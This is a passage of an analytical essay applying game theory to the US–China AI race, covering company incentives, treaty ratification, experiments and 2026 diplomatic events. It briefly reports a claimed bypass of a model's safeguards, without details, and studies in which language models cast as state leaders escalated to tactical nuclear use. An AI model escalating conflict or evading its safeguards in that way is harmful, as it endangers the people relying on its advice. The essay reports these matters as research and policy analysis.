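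Powell's condition suggests that the two sides should take turns making small concessions. If war would destroy 10% of the stake, no single step should shift either side's chance of winning by more than about 11 points. A leader in AI could switch off its chips in batches as the follower admitted inspectors to one group of sites after another. Chips are easier to divide this way than a handful of bombs, but knowledge is not, because researchers who have learned how to build a dangerous system will still know how after the chips are off. Some steps, such as giving up the one system that guarantees the lead, may also be too large in any order.

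Trager observes that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because it let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons, with only a vague commitment to disarm eventually. A similar AI agreement would keep the leader ahead, as the technology-sharing pact does. The leader would find it easier to sign, but the follower would still have the fear that makes attack tempting.

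## Dropping the assumption of two single-minded states

If two states agreed to trade chip shutdowns for inspections step by step, companies would have to switch off the chips, legislators would have to approve the terms, and other countries would have to not make up for the lost computing power. The models discussed so far mostly leave these actors out, and they assume that both governments weigh costs and benefits.

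### A government and its companies

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose aims differ from its own and whose actions it cannot fully observe. A government that wants its AI companies to go slowly has this problem. In the earlier stag hunt, racing gave a state an advantage worth 1.6 but exposed it to a danger that lowered its payoff by 3, so it held back if its rival did. Suppose a company would gain the same 1.6 but counts only 1 of the 3, because a disaster would mostly hurt other people. It gains 0.6 by secretly ignoring an order to slow down, so it obeys only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least 0.6. The penalty must therefore be at least 3 if the chance of detection is 20%, but only 1 if the chance is 60%.

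A state can therefore race even if its government would rather not, and a rival has to allow for this. Suppose the follower thinks the leader's government is 70% likely to mean its promise of restraint, and each of its companies is 90% likely to obey. With one company, the chance of restraint is 63%, above the 53% the follower needs to hold back too. With three companies that decide independently, the chance falls to 51%, and the follower races. This assumes that one disobedient company is as threatening as a whole country racing, which may be too pessimistic.

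The problem also limits disclosure, since a government can reveal only what it knows. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest in-house models are now too dangerous to release. Officials might not learn this from the companies' public statements. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter gave officials some evidence about opinion inside the companies, but the signatories may not be typical of employees there.

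### The withdrawal of two models in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, which it did that night. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that only ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order making government vetting of new models voluntary.

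The US government can evidently control what US companies release. But an order about who may use a model does not by itself stop the developer from training the next one, and most proposed agreements would have to limit training.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is only the company's account. The two sides could not agree on what a bypass meant even though the government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a foreign inspector would usually have less information than that.

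Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. When officials can impose controls in an afternoon and remove them 18 days later, a rival can see that the government is able to act but has little assurance that the government will keep acting. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the executive order behind the vetting scheme rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. In October the administration had still not published the resulting framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question would matter a good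 deal to anyone designing joint inspections.

### Companies that ask for limits

In the United States in late 2026, the big AI laboratories publicly favoured more caution than the government did, roughly the reverse of the textbook problem, in which the principal wants caution and the agent wants speed. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the other three of the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China on safety while export controls stayed in place. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that safety was up to the developers and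 that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, turned the proposals into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. Embedded evaluators are a standard remedy for a principal-agent problem because they raise the chance of detection. In the example above, raising that chance from 20% to 60% cut the necessary penalty by two-thirds.

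Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs and small firms could not. A compliance cost of $10 million a year, for example, would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and half of revenue for one with $20 million. If competition from small firms costs the large company more than $10 million a year, it profits from the rule even if the rule does nothing for safety. A request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a company is concerned about safety, since a company that cared only about profit would make the same request.

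Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence. VandeHei and Allen note that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company already applies a 14-day version of the proposed wait. This is much shorter than the full 60 to 90 days, as one would expect of a company willing to slow down a little by itself and a lot if its rivals must do the same.

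The charge of capture and the case for the law can both be right, because a rule that drove out competitors might also reduce the danger. In several of the models above, competitors take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. Sacks's complaint was mainly about small custom AI models, so a law that covered only frontier developers would address much of it, although some safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models.

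The wait would also affect the race abroad. Suppose the leader and the follower each need six months for a new generation of models, and the leader is six months ahead. If the leader's law adds a three-month wait during which other work on the next model stops, the leader needs nine months per generation. It then loses three months of its lead with each generation and has no lead left after two. This makes coordination with China central to Amodei's plan, unless export controls slow the follower by as much.

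### Bargaining abroad and at home

A leader who wants an agreement has to negotiate both with the rival and with people at home who can block the result. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. The terms a leader could get approved at home are the leader's win-set, and an agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

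Suppose an AI agreement fixes how many months ahead of its rival the United States may stay, and the rival's leadership will accept a lead of up to 7 months. The American president would accept any lead, but each senator has a minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 12 months. A simple majority of senators would approve a lead of 6 months or more, so a deal at 6 or 7 months would be possible if a simple majority were enough. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, and that many would approve only a lead of at least 8 months. The two states then race, although the president and the rival's leadership both wanted an agreement.

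A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If the follower would accept up to 9 months, the two-thirds rule leaves only deals of 8 to 9 months, which are the ones the leader likes best. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to get a deal approved at home. The true difficulty is another form of private information, and it is probably easier to check in a country with public votes than in one where a few officials decide in private.

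Putnam distinguished a leader who breaks an agreement on purpose from one who signs in good faith and then cannot carry it out. An American president could fail in the second way for several reasons. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download. A president who promised to stop American companies from publishing such models might lose in court. California, New York and Illinois also have their own laws on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so developers already answer to several governments.

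Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the second was received coolly. The set of acceptable terms may soon change, since Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Industry is also divided. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has opposed Amodei all year over China and open models. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it just as easily. A government's promise is more believable when it has won approval that is hard to get.

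### A third state

Suppose three states can each hold back or race. Each state that holds back gives up progress worth 3 but makes all three safer, which is worth 2 to each. If all three hold back, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. A state that races while the other two hold back gets 4, because it benefits from their restraint without giving up any progress, which economists call free-riding.

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The third column of the table gives the outsider's payoff. In the last column, each restrained state also loses 1.5 for every state that races, because it falls behind.

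| States holding back | Each restrained state | Each racing state | Each restrained state, if falling behind costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – |

Without the cost of falling behind, the full coalition is unstable. If one state leaves, the other two still prefer holding back (1 each) to a general race (0 each), so a threat to resume racing would not be credible. They keep holding back, and the state that left gets 4 instead of 3. A coalition of two is stable, because if either state left, the last one would race too and everyone would get 0.

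Rivalry can make the full coalition stable. When falling behind lowers a state's payoff by 1.5, two states will not hold back without the third, so the threat to resume racing becomes credible, and a state that left would get 0 instead of 3. But the third state now has a veto and can demand concessions for joining. In this example, two states can keep an agreement and tolerate a free-rider if its racing lowers their payoffs by less than 1. If the loss is larger, they need the third state to sign or some way to slow it down.

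Countries that produce chips and chipmaking machines could slow the outsider. If Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to supply it, the harm from its racing might fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and an agreement between two states would work again. They would lose sales by refusing, so the signatories might have to compensate them. An agreement that omitted allies would leave a large gap. If American companies could train systems in an allied country, China would reasonably count that country's chips as American.

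Openly released models can help outsiders catch up without racing. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Published models also make second place more valuable, which reduces the reward for racing. Whether they help or harm an agreement depends largely on whether they are dangerous in themselves.

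### Governments that misread

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 30% likely to be benign, and the rival makes a gesture that a benign state is three times as likely to make as a hostile one. The odds that the rival is benign rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 56%, which is high enough for the government to show restraint in the stag hunt if benign states hold back. If the government suspects a trick and treats the gesture as only 1.5 times as likely to come from a benign state, its estimate rises only to 39% and it races.

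Jervis also found that leaders see other governments as more unified and deliberate than those governments are. A foreign analyst might think the June withdrawal and the reversal 18 days later were planned, when they may have resulted from a quarrel between a company and a department. So a model with a single-minded rival may be more accurate about how a government sees its opponent than about the opponent itself.

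Loss aversion, another departure from the standard model, can make a race harder to stop than to prevent. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, often about twice as heavily. If the states in the stag hunt are already racing, a government may treat its payoff of 3 as normal. Dropping to 1.4 by holding back alone then feels like a loss of 3.2 instead of 1.6, and the trust it needs before it holds back rises from 53% to 70%. If the government is used to mutual restraint and treats that payoff of 6 as normal, every other outcome is a loss, so all the gaps double and the threshold stays at 53%.

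### Players that copy success

Evolutionary models drop the assumption that players calculate. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), players in a large population race in pairs and tend to copy those who have done better. They are more likely to do so when the difference in payoffs is larger. Players also occasionally try something new.

A team that takes precautions pays for them and needs a given number of rounds to win the prize. One that ignores safety works s times as fast but loses everything with probability p. Teams that finish together share the prize. When the prize is close and large, little else matters. Measured in prizes per normal-length race, two safe teams get 0.5 each, two unsafe teams get (1 − p)s/2 each, and an unsafe team gets (1 − p)s against a safe one, which gets nothing. Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe ones when

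p > 1 − 1/s.

Copying favours safety only if safe teams do better against a mixture of half safe and half unsafe opponents, which requires 0.5 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all teams acted safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads. The table compares this outcome with what calculating players would do.

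| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Calculating players | Copying players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Either | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Either | Safe |

The two methods agree in the first two rows. In the last two, the game is a stag hunt, where calculation alone cannot determine the outcome, and copying leads to the outcome that requires less trust. At a 70% chance of disaster, a team would have to be 82% sure that its rival would take precautions before taking them itself, so precautions die out. At 90%, it would have to be only 18% sure, so precautions spread. Replacing calculation with copying therefore makes less difference than one might expect.

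In Han and colleagues' model, safe behaviour usually spreads without help when the prize is far off and income along the way matters more. If disaster is also unlikely, a regulator may have to encourage risk-taking. When more than two teams race for a nearby prize, unsafe behaviour prevails against everyone's interest under a wider range of conditions, because a single reckless team is enough to win.

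The later paper *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) put the players in networks. The results barely changed when every player had the same number of connections, but unsafe development fell considerably when a few players had many more connections than the rest. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on the few most influential players.

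Actors can learn by copying only if there are many races to learn from, and two governments approaching superintelligence may get only one. The models fit everyday safety practices better. Amodei describes a similar process, in which other companies adopt a practice after hearing from recruits that it was why they chose Anthropic. He runs Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible.

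### Whether talk of a race creates one

Constructivists, who study how ideas and identities shape what states want, object that rational choice models treat the race as existing independently of what people call it. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that describing AI competition as an arms race is "a performative act" that helps produce the competition it is meant to explain by shaping budgets, military plans and industrial policy.

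A rational choice theorist can accept much of this and reply that talk works through beliefs and payoffs. If each government in the stag hunt is 60% sure that the other will hold back, both hold back. If a year of speeches about a race lowers that to 45%, both race, and each sees the other do what the speeches predicted. Talk can also make coming second more politically damaging. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a change in beliefs about the rival does not change what either government does. The constructivist charge therefore matters most if the critics of racing are right about the payoffs.

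This reply is incomplete, because a model can show what follows when two states come to see each other as enemies, by raising enmity in the formulas, but it doesn't explain why they came to do so. The thesis also qualifies its own criticism. It distinguishes races for resources such as chips, races in usable weapons, and races that governments present as a matter of survival, and it finds that the last kind can create reasons to cooperate. Frightening language may push states toward racing or cooperation, depending on whether it makes them fear the rival or the technology.

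### When two unified states are enough

The simple model is good enough when the details it omits would not change either state's choice. If both governments would race whatever they expected of each other, a modeller can ignore misread signals, but not mistaken beliefs about the danger. If no third state can get close enough to make restraint unattractive, the model needs only two players. Treating a government and its companies as one actor is reasonable for the release of a finished model, since the US government stopped one within hours, but much less reasonable for training that officials cannot see.

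The model also suits a crisis better than a treaty, because in a crisis a few people decide within days. A model of a treaty should at least add a ratification vote and a third state, because either can prevent an agreement that both leaders want.

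## Testing the models against experiments and what states have done

A modeller needs evidence that real states are playing the game in the model, and seeing them race is not enough. Suppose two states are racing in the example from the section on payoffs, where racing against a restrained rival gains a state 1.6. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma because the danger, c, is only 1. They may be in a stag hunt with a c of 3, where each state would need to be 53% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself, but is only 40% sure. Or c may be 3 while both governments believe it is 0.1. An outsider would see the same data centres, budgets and speeches about winning in all three cases.

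Different explanations for why states race fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call observational equivalence. The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. States in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties for racing, states in a stag hunt need reassurance, and governments that underrate the danger need evidence of it.

### What would separate the explanations

The three explanations imply different responses by a racing state if conditions changed. The table assumes that the state believes what it sees.

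| Event | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Stag hunt without trust (c = 3) | Danger seems negligible (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival pauses in full view | Keeps racing | Pauses too | Keeps racing |
| The rival offers mutual inspection, with no penalty for cheating | Keeps racing, whatever it signs | Accepts, and pauses if inspectors find that the rival has | Refuses unless inspection costs almost nothing |
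| The rival offers inspection and can punish cheating quickly | Accepts if inspection costs less than 1 | Accepts if inspection costs less than 3 | Refuses unless inspection costs almost nothing |
| Strong new evidence of danger appears | Keeps racing unless it now puts c above 1.6 | Needs less trust, so it may pause | Begins to want an agreement |

The third row offers a way to measure what a government believes. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing by c, so a state that expects a race without an agreement should give up no more than c for one that works. If a government accepted inspections that it regarded as a loss of 2, it would show that it believes c is at least 2, which rules out a prisoner's dilemma at these values. A refusal would show less, because the government may doubt that the inspections would work.

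The first row would be the most informative, but neither the United States nor China has paused its AI development in full view of the other. If one did, the other might keep racing even in a stag hunt because it suspected a trick, and an outsider would then mistake its payoffs for those of a prisoner's dilemma. A state in a prisoner's dilemma also has a reason to sound cooperative, since it gains if its rival slows down. Every test of the payoffs therefore also tests an assumption about what the state believed at the time.

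### A race between paired participants

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and see what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired up participants and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a participant forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The analysis covers 338 people, who played an average of about 9.5 rounds each.

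Each Unsafe choice also raised the participant's own risk of a setback, which could occur only if that participant won or tied. The risk was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, and the treatments differed only in this maximum. A participant who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 5%, 30% or 45% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before the analysis, and the data supported none of them. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they chose Unsafe often in both treatments. Their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict who would choose Unsafe. Participants took more risks in the 10% treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant once the race was under way.

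The positive findings come from exploratory analysis, which researchers carry out after seeing the data and which is more likely to pick up chance patterns. The most reliable finding is that participants copied reckless choices. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Participants who began with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

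The finding in the title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so people who were behind took more risks. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out participants' first-round play. For people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients point slightly the other way, with a larger lead associated with more Unsafe play.

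Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model in which players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of these and then copy their opponent. The model reproduced the broad differences between treatments, but it fitted best when payoffs had very little influence on which strategies spread. The fit therefore gives little support to the idea that people work out which choices bring higher payoffs.

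The copying is hard to interpret because it has several possible explanations. People in a stag hunt should respond to what the other player does, and so should people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who are using the threat of retaliation. Simple annoyance would also produce the same pattern.

The experiment is most useful to governments as a warning against relying on penalties alone. If racers watch each other more closely than they watch the risk, raising an already large penalty may achieve little. The experiment cannot show whether states are in a stag hunt, because only the reckless winner could suffer the setback, while in most of the AI models a disaster harms both sides. Participants also could not sign a treaty or send inspectors. A cabinet with months to deliberate and its country at risk might be much more careful than one person playing for small stakes, or it might be less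 careful if officials compete to look tough.

A similar experiment could address the question more directly if a disaster wiped out both players' earnings and one player could visibly stop. Yoder and Haynes's experiment came closer to this because it tested whether a costly gesture builds trust.

### Language models as players

Some researchers have replaced the human participants with AI models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that five language models, playing the leaders of eight imaginary countries, tended to build up arms and to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every crisis.

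These studies are weak evidence about states. A language model is trained on much writing about deterrence, war games and fictional wars, so it may reproduce how people write about crises instead of how leaders behave in them. It also doesn't answer to voters, deal with generals or risk losing a country, as leaders do. Small changes in the instructions can change its choices. Running one model a thousand times is more like questioning one person a thousand times than surveying a thousand leaders. The studies are better evidence about a different danger, the advice governments would get if they consulted such models in a crisis.

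### What statistics on past arms races can show

Historical data avoid the problem of small stakes because the decisions were real. The best-known result is about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race and 3 of the other 71.

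Later work weakened the result. Critics pointed out that Wallace had counted the two world wars many times, once for each pair of countries. In 1983, Paul Diehl measured arms races differently and found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that most wars followed no such build-up. Susan Sample later found a link between build-ups and war before 1945 but no clear link afterwards. Even a firm link would not show that arms cause wars, because states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it.

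The evidence that rivals respond to each other's military spending is also mixed. Statisticians who applied Richardson's equations to American and Soviet budgets often found that each country's spending followed its own previous budget more closely than its rival's. In a 2007 review, Paul Dunne and Ron Smith found some support for a reaction between India and Pakistan but little between Greece and Turkey, and the estimates were sensitive to the period and the method. Poor data explain part of this. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles, so any earlier study of the superpowers had used figures that were badly wrong.

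A weak reaction in the data does not show that rivalry matters less than domestic politics, because two states can spend solely because of each other and still barely respond to changes in each other's spending. In the earlier spending contest, with a prize of 100 and m at 1, each state spends 25. If one then raises its spending by a fifth, to 30, the other's best reply is to spend 24.8, almost the same as before, although neither state would spend anything if it had no rival.

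It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see an action-reaction race when both states are responding to the same change. If the prize rises from 100 to 144, both states raise their spending from 25 to 36. Their budgets move together, as they would in a race, but each is responding to the prize. Two states' AI budgets might likewise rise together because chips had improved or customers were paying more, even if neither government was reacting to the other. A better test would look for changes that affected only one state, such as a cut in its chip supply, and check whether the other state's spending then changed.

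States choose which arms control treaties to sign, and this selection makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. Suppose 80 of 100 countries would never want a nuclear weapon and 20 would. All 80 sign a ban, as do 5 of the others, and the ban changes nobody's behaviour. Only 6% of the signatories then seek a bomb, against 100% of the countries that stayed out, so a useless treaty looks extremely effective. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and concluded that the treaty had still reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Their result is encouraging, but it depends on how well they could estimate what the signatories would have done without the treaty. An AI treaty between two states would be even harder to assess, because it would provide only one case to study.

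### Chips for sale and chips withheld

Recent events involving the United States and China allow a more direct comparison. Comparing the models fairly means asking what each model's assumptions implied before an event and whether the opposite event would have counted against it, rather than choosing whichever model fits afterward. By that standard, American export controls do little to distinguish the models, because a leader would want to raise its rival's costs in a spending contest, in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt where it expected the rival to race.

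On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thought a small lead would decide everything should not sell any chips that speed up its rival's progress. The licences are therefore evidence against the view that this administration believes in the payoffs Aschenbrenner described. They fit a smaller first-mover advantage, or a government that also listens to chipmakers.

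Bessent added that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. In the simple contest, a follower buys the best compute available until another unit is no longer worth its price, so China's reluctance to buy is hard to explain with that model. It makes more sense if China expects Washington to cut off supplies once China depends on them, which is a commitment problem. However, this is the account of one American official, who had an interest in showing that the controls were working and that China was far behind.

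China also has technology to withhold, and in October 2026 it published draft export controls on AI technologies. In Gan's model of copying and Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, useful knowledge passes only from leader to follower, so the follower has nothing worth controlling. The draft counts against that assumption, but it is poor evidence for any particular alternative, because China might want the controls to retaliate, to trade away later, or to protect an industry that is ahead in some fields. Better evidence would be which controls China enforces and whether it relaxes them when the United States relaxes its own.

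The clearest case of conditional cooperation is the truce of November 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to effectively eliminate its current and proposed export controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that the American concessions included delaying an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until 10 November 2026. Under the Chinese text, which the newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated, China would suspend countermeasures for one year once a matching American suspension took effect.

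These short, reversible and matching concessions fit what the theory of repeated games predicts for rivals who can't rely on a court. They don't fit well with a one-shot game or with the grim trigger, under which the states would never have stopped retaliating. But this bargain was about trade, where a cheated state can respond next month and lose little in the meantime. It is weak evidence that the same two governments could restrain AI development, where a state that cheated might have won before the other could respond.

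The truce also did not extend to AI, even though Fearon's bargaining theory assumes that states can usually widen a deal to include other issues. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the new Board of Trade was aimed at "non-sensitive goods" and excluded advanced chips, AI and export controls. The two governments may have seen no AI bargain worth having, or they may not have trusted each other to keep one. Excluding AI is consistent with both explanations.

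### The September agreement

Four months later, in September, China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The next round was set for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI.

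Neither side made a concession it could not easily reverse. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

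The agreement is consistent with almost every model in which states share a risk. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma would still want to hear about each other's accidents, and Schelling and Halperin expected enemies to cooperate on this kind of problem. The agreement is hard to reconcile with models in which the rivals have no common interests, such as the basic spending contest, and with the view that neither government sees any danger in AI.

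A rough calculation shows that such an agreement is only weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt without trust and negligible perceived danger are equally likely, and that states would open a dialogue like this one 80%, 90% and 60% of the time under the three explanations. After the announcement, the probability of a stag hunt rises from 33% to 0.9/2.3, or 39%. If one state had instead paused and the other had followed, and the chances of that were 5%, 60% and 5%, the probability would have risen to 86%. These percentages are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similar contrast, because every kind of state gives up little by talking, which isn't true of pausing.

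### Whether the November round took place

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI, among other subjects.

There is no public sign that officials had also held a separate session by then. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article about what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round only as scheduled for November. The leaders' meeting may have replaced the round, or officials may have met without announcing it.

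After the leaders' meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government described a way to check this. Xi and President Biden had said in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new statement extends an existing promise to more weapons.

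Cheap-talk models easily explain these results, since a state that plans to break either promise loses nothing by making it. The results are harder to reconcile with payoffs under which both states would pause without a treaty, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues when losing control is ten times as bad as a safe win is good. Both states are still developing AI quickly, so either at least one government does not believe it has those payoffs, or the payoffs are wrong.

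The timing of the new chip controls fits poorly with theories of reassurance. In Kydd's model, a leader that wanted to build trust would make a sacrifice that a hostile state would avoid, but the United States tightened its controls three days before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new controls among the threats to the improvement in relations. This does not show that Kydd's theory is wrong, because Washington may not have been trying to reassure anyone. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

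Taken at face value, those remarks suggest that the leader prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or that it does not think the danger is large. They count against modelling American preferences as a stag hunt. The administration also kept this position after the heads of the largest American laboratories had asked for a slower pace, a request that could have counted as the new evidence of danger in the table. But officials had reason to suspect the companies' motives, so they might still respond to better evidence.

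Xi's statements are even harder to use as evidence. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the same meeting Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. A follower would ask for coordination whether it feared disaster or only wanted the leader to slow down. Aumann objected to believing promises in a stag hunt for the same reason. An offer to open Chinese data centres to inspectors would distinguish these motives much better than a speech.

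The mix of talks and chip controls might also have arisen because different departments were responsible for each. The Treasury led the AI talks, while the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Bessent had earlier voiced disagreements with the commerce secretary over chips, though he played them down after the meeting. A model with a single decision-maker cannot represent such disagreements. But a government with a single plan could also choose to compete over chips and cooperate on accidents, so the events do not show that the simpler model fails.

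The incident channel will provide a fairer test because the models can be applied before anyone knows the result. In Ding's model, a confidential channel made advanced laboratories more willing to issue warnings because it hid them from the rival. The new channel lacks this advantage because it sends the alert to the rival. If Ding is right, the United States will send few early alerts about systems that China does not already know about, and most alerts will concern released models or accidents that would have become public anyway. A prompt, detailed American warning about an unreleased system would be evidence against the model.
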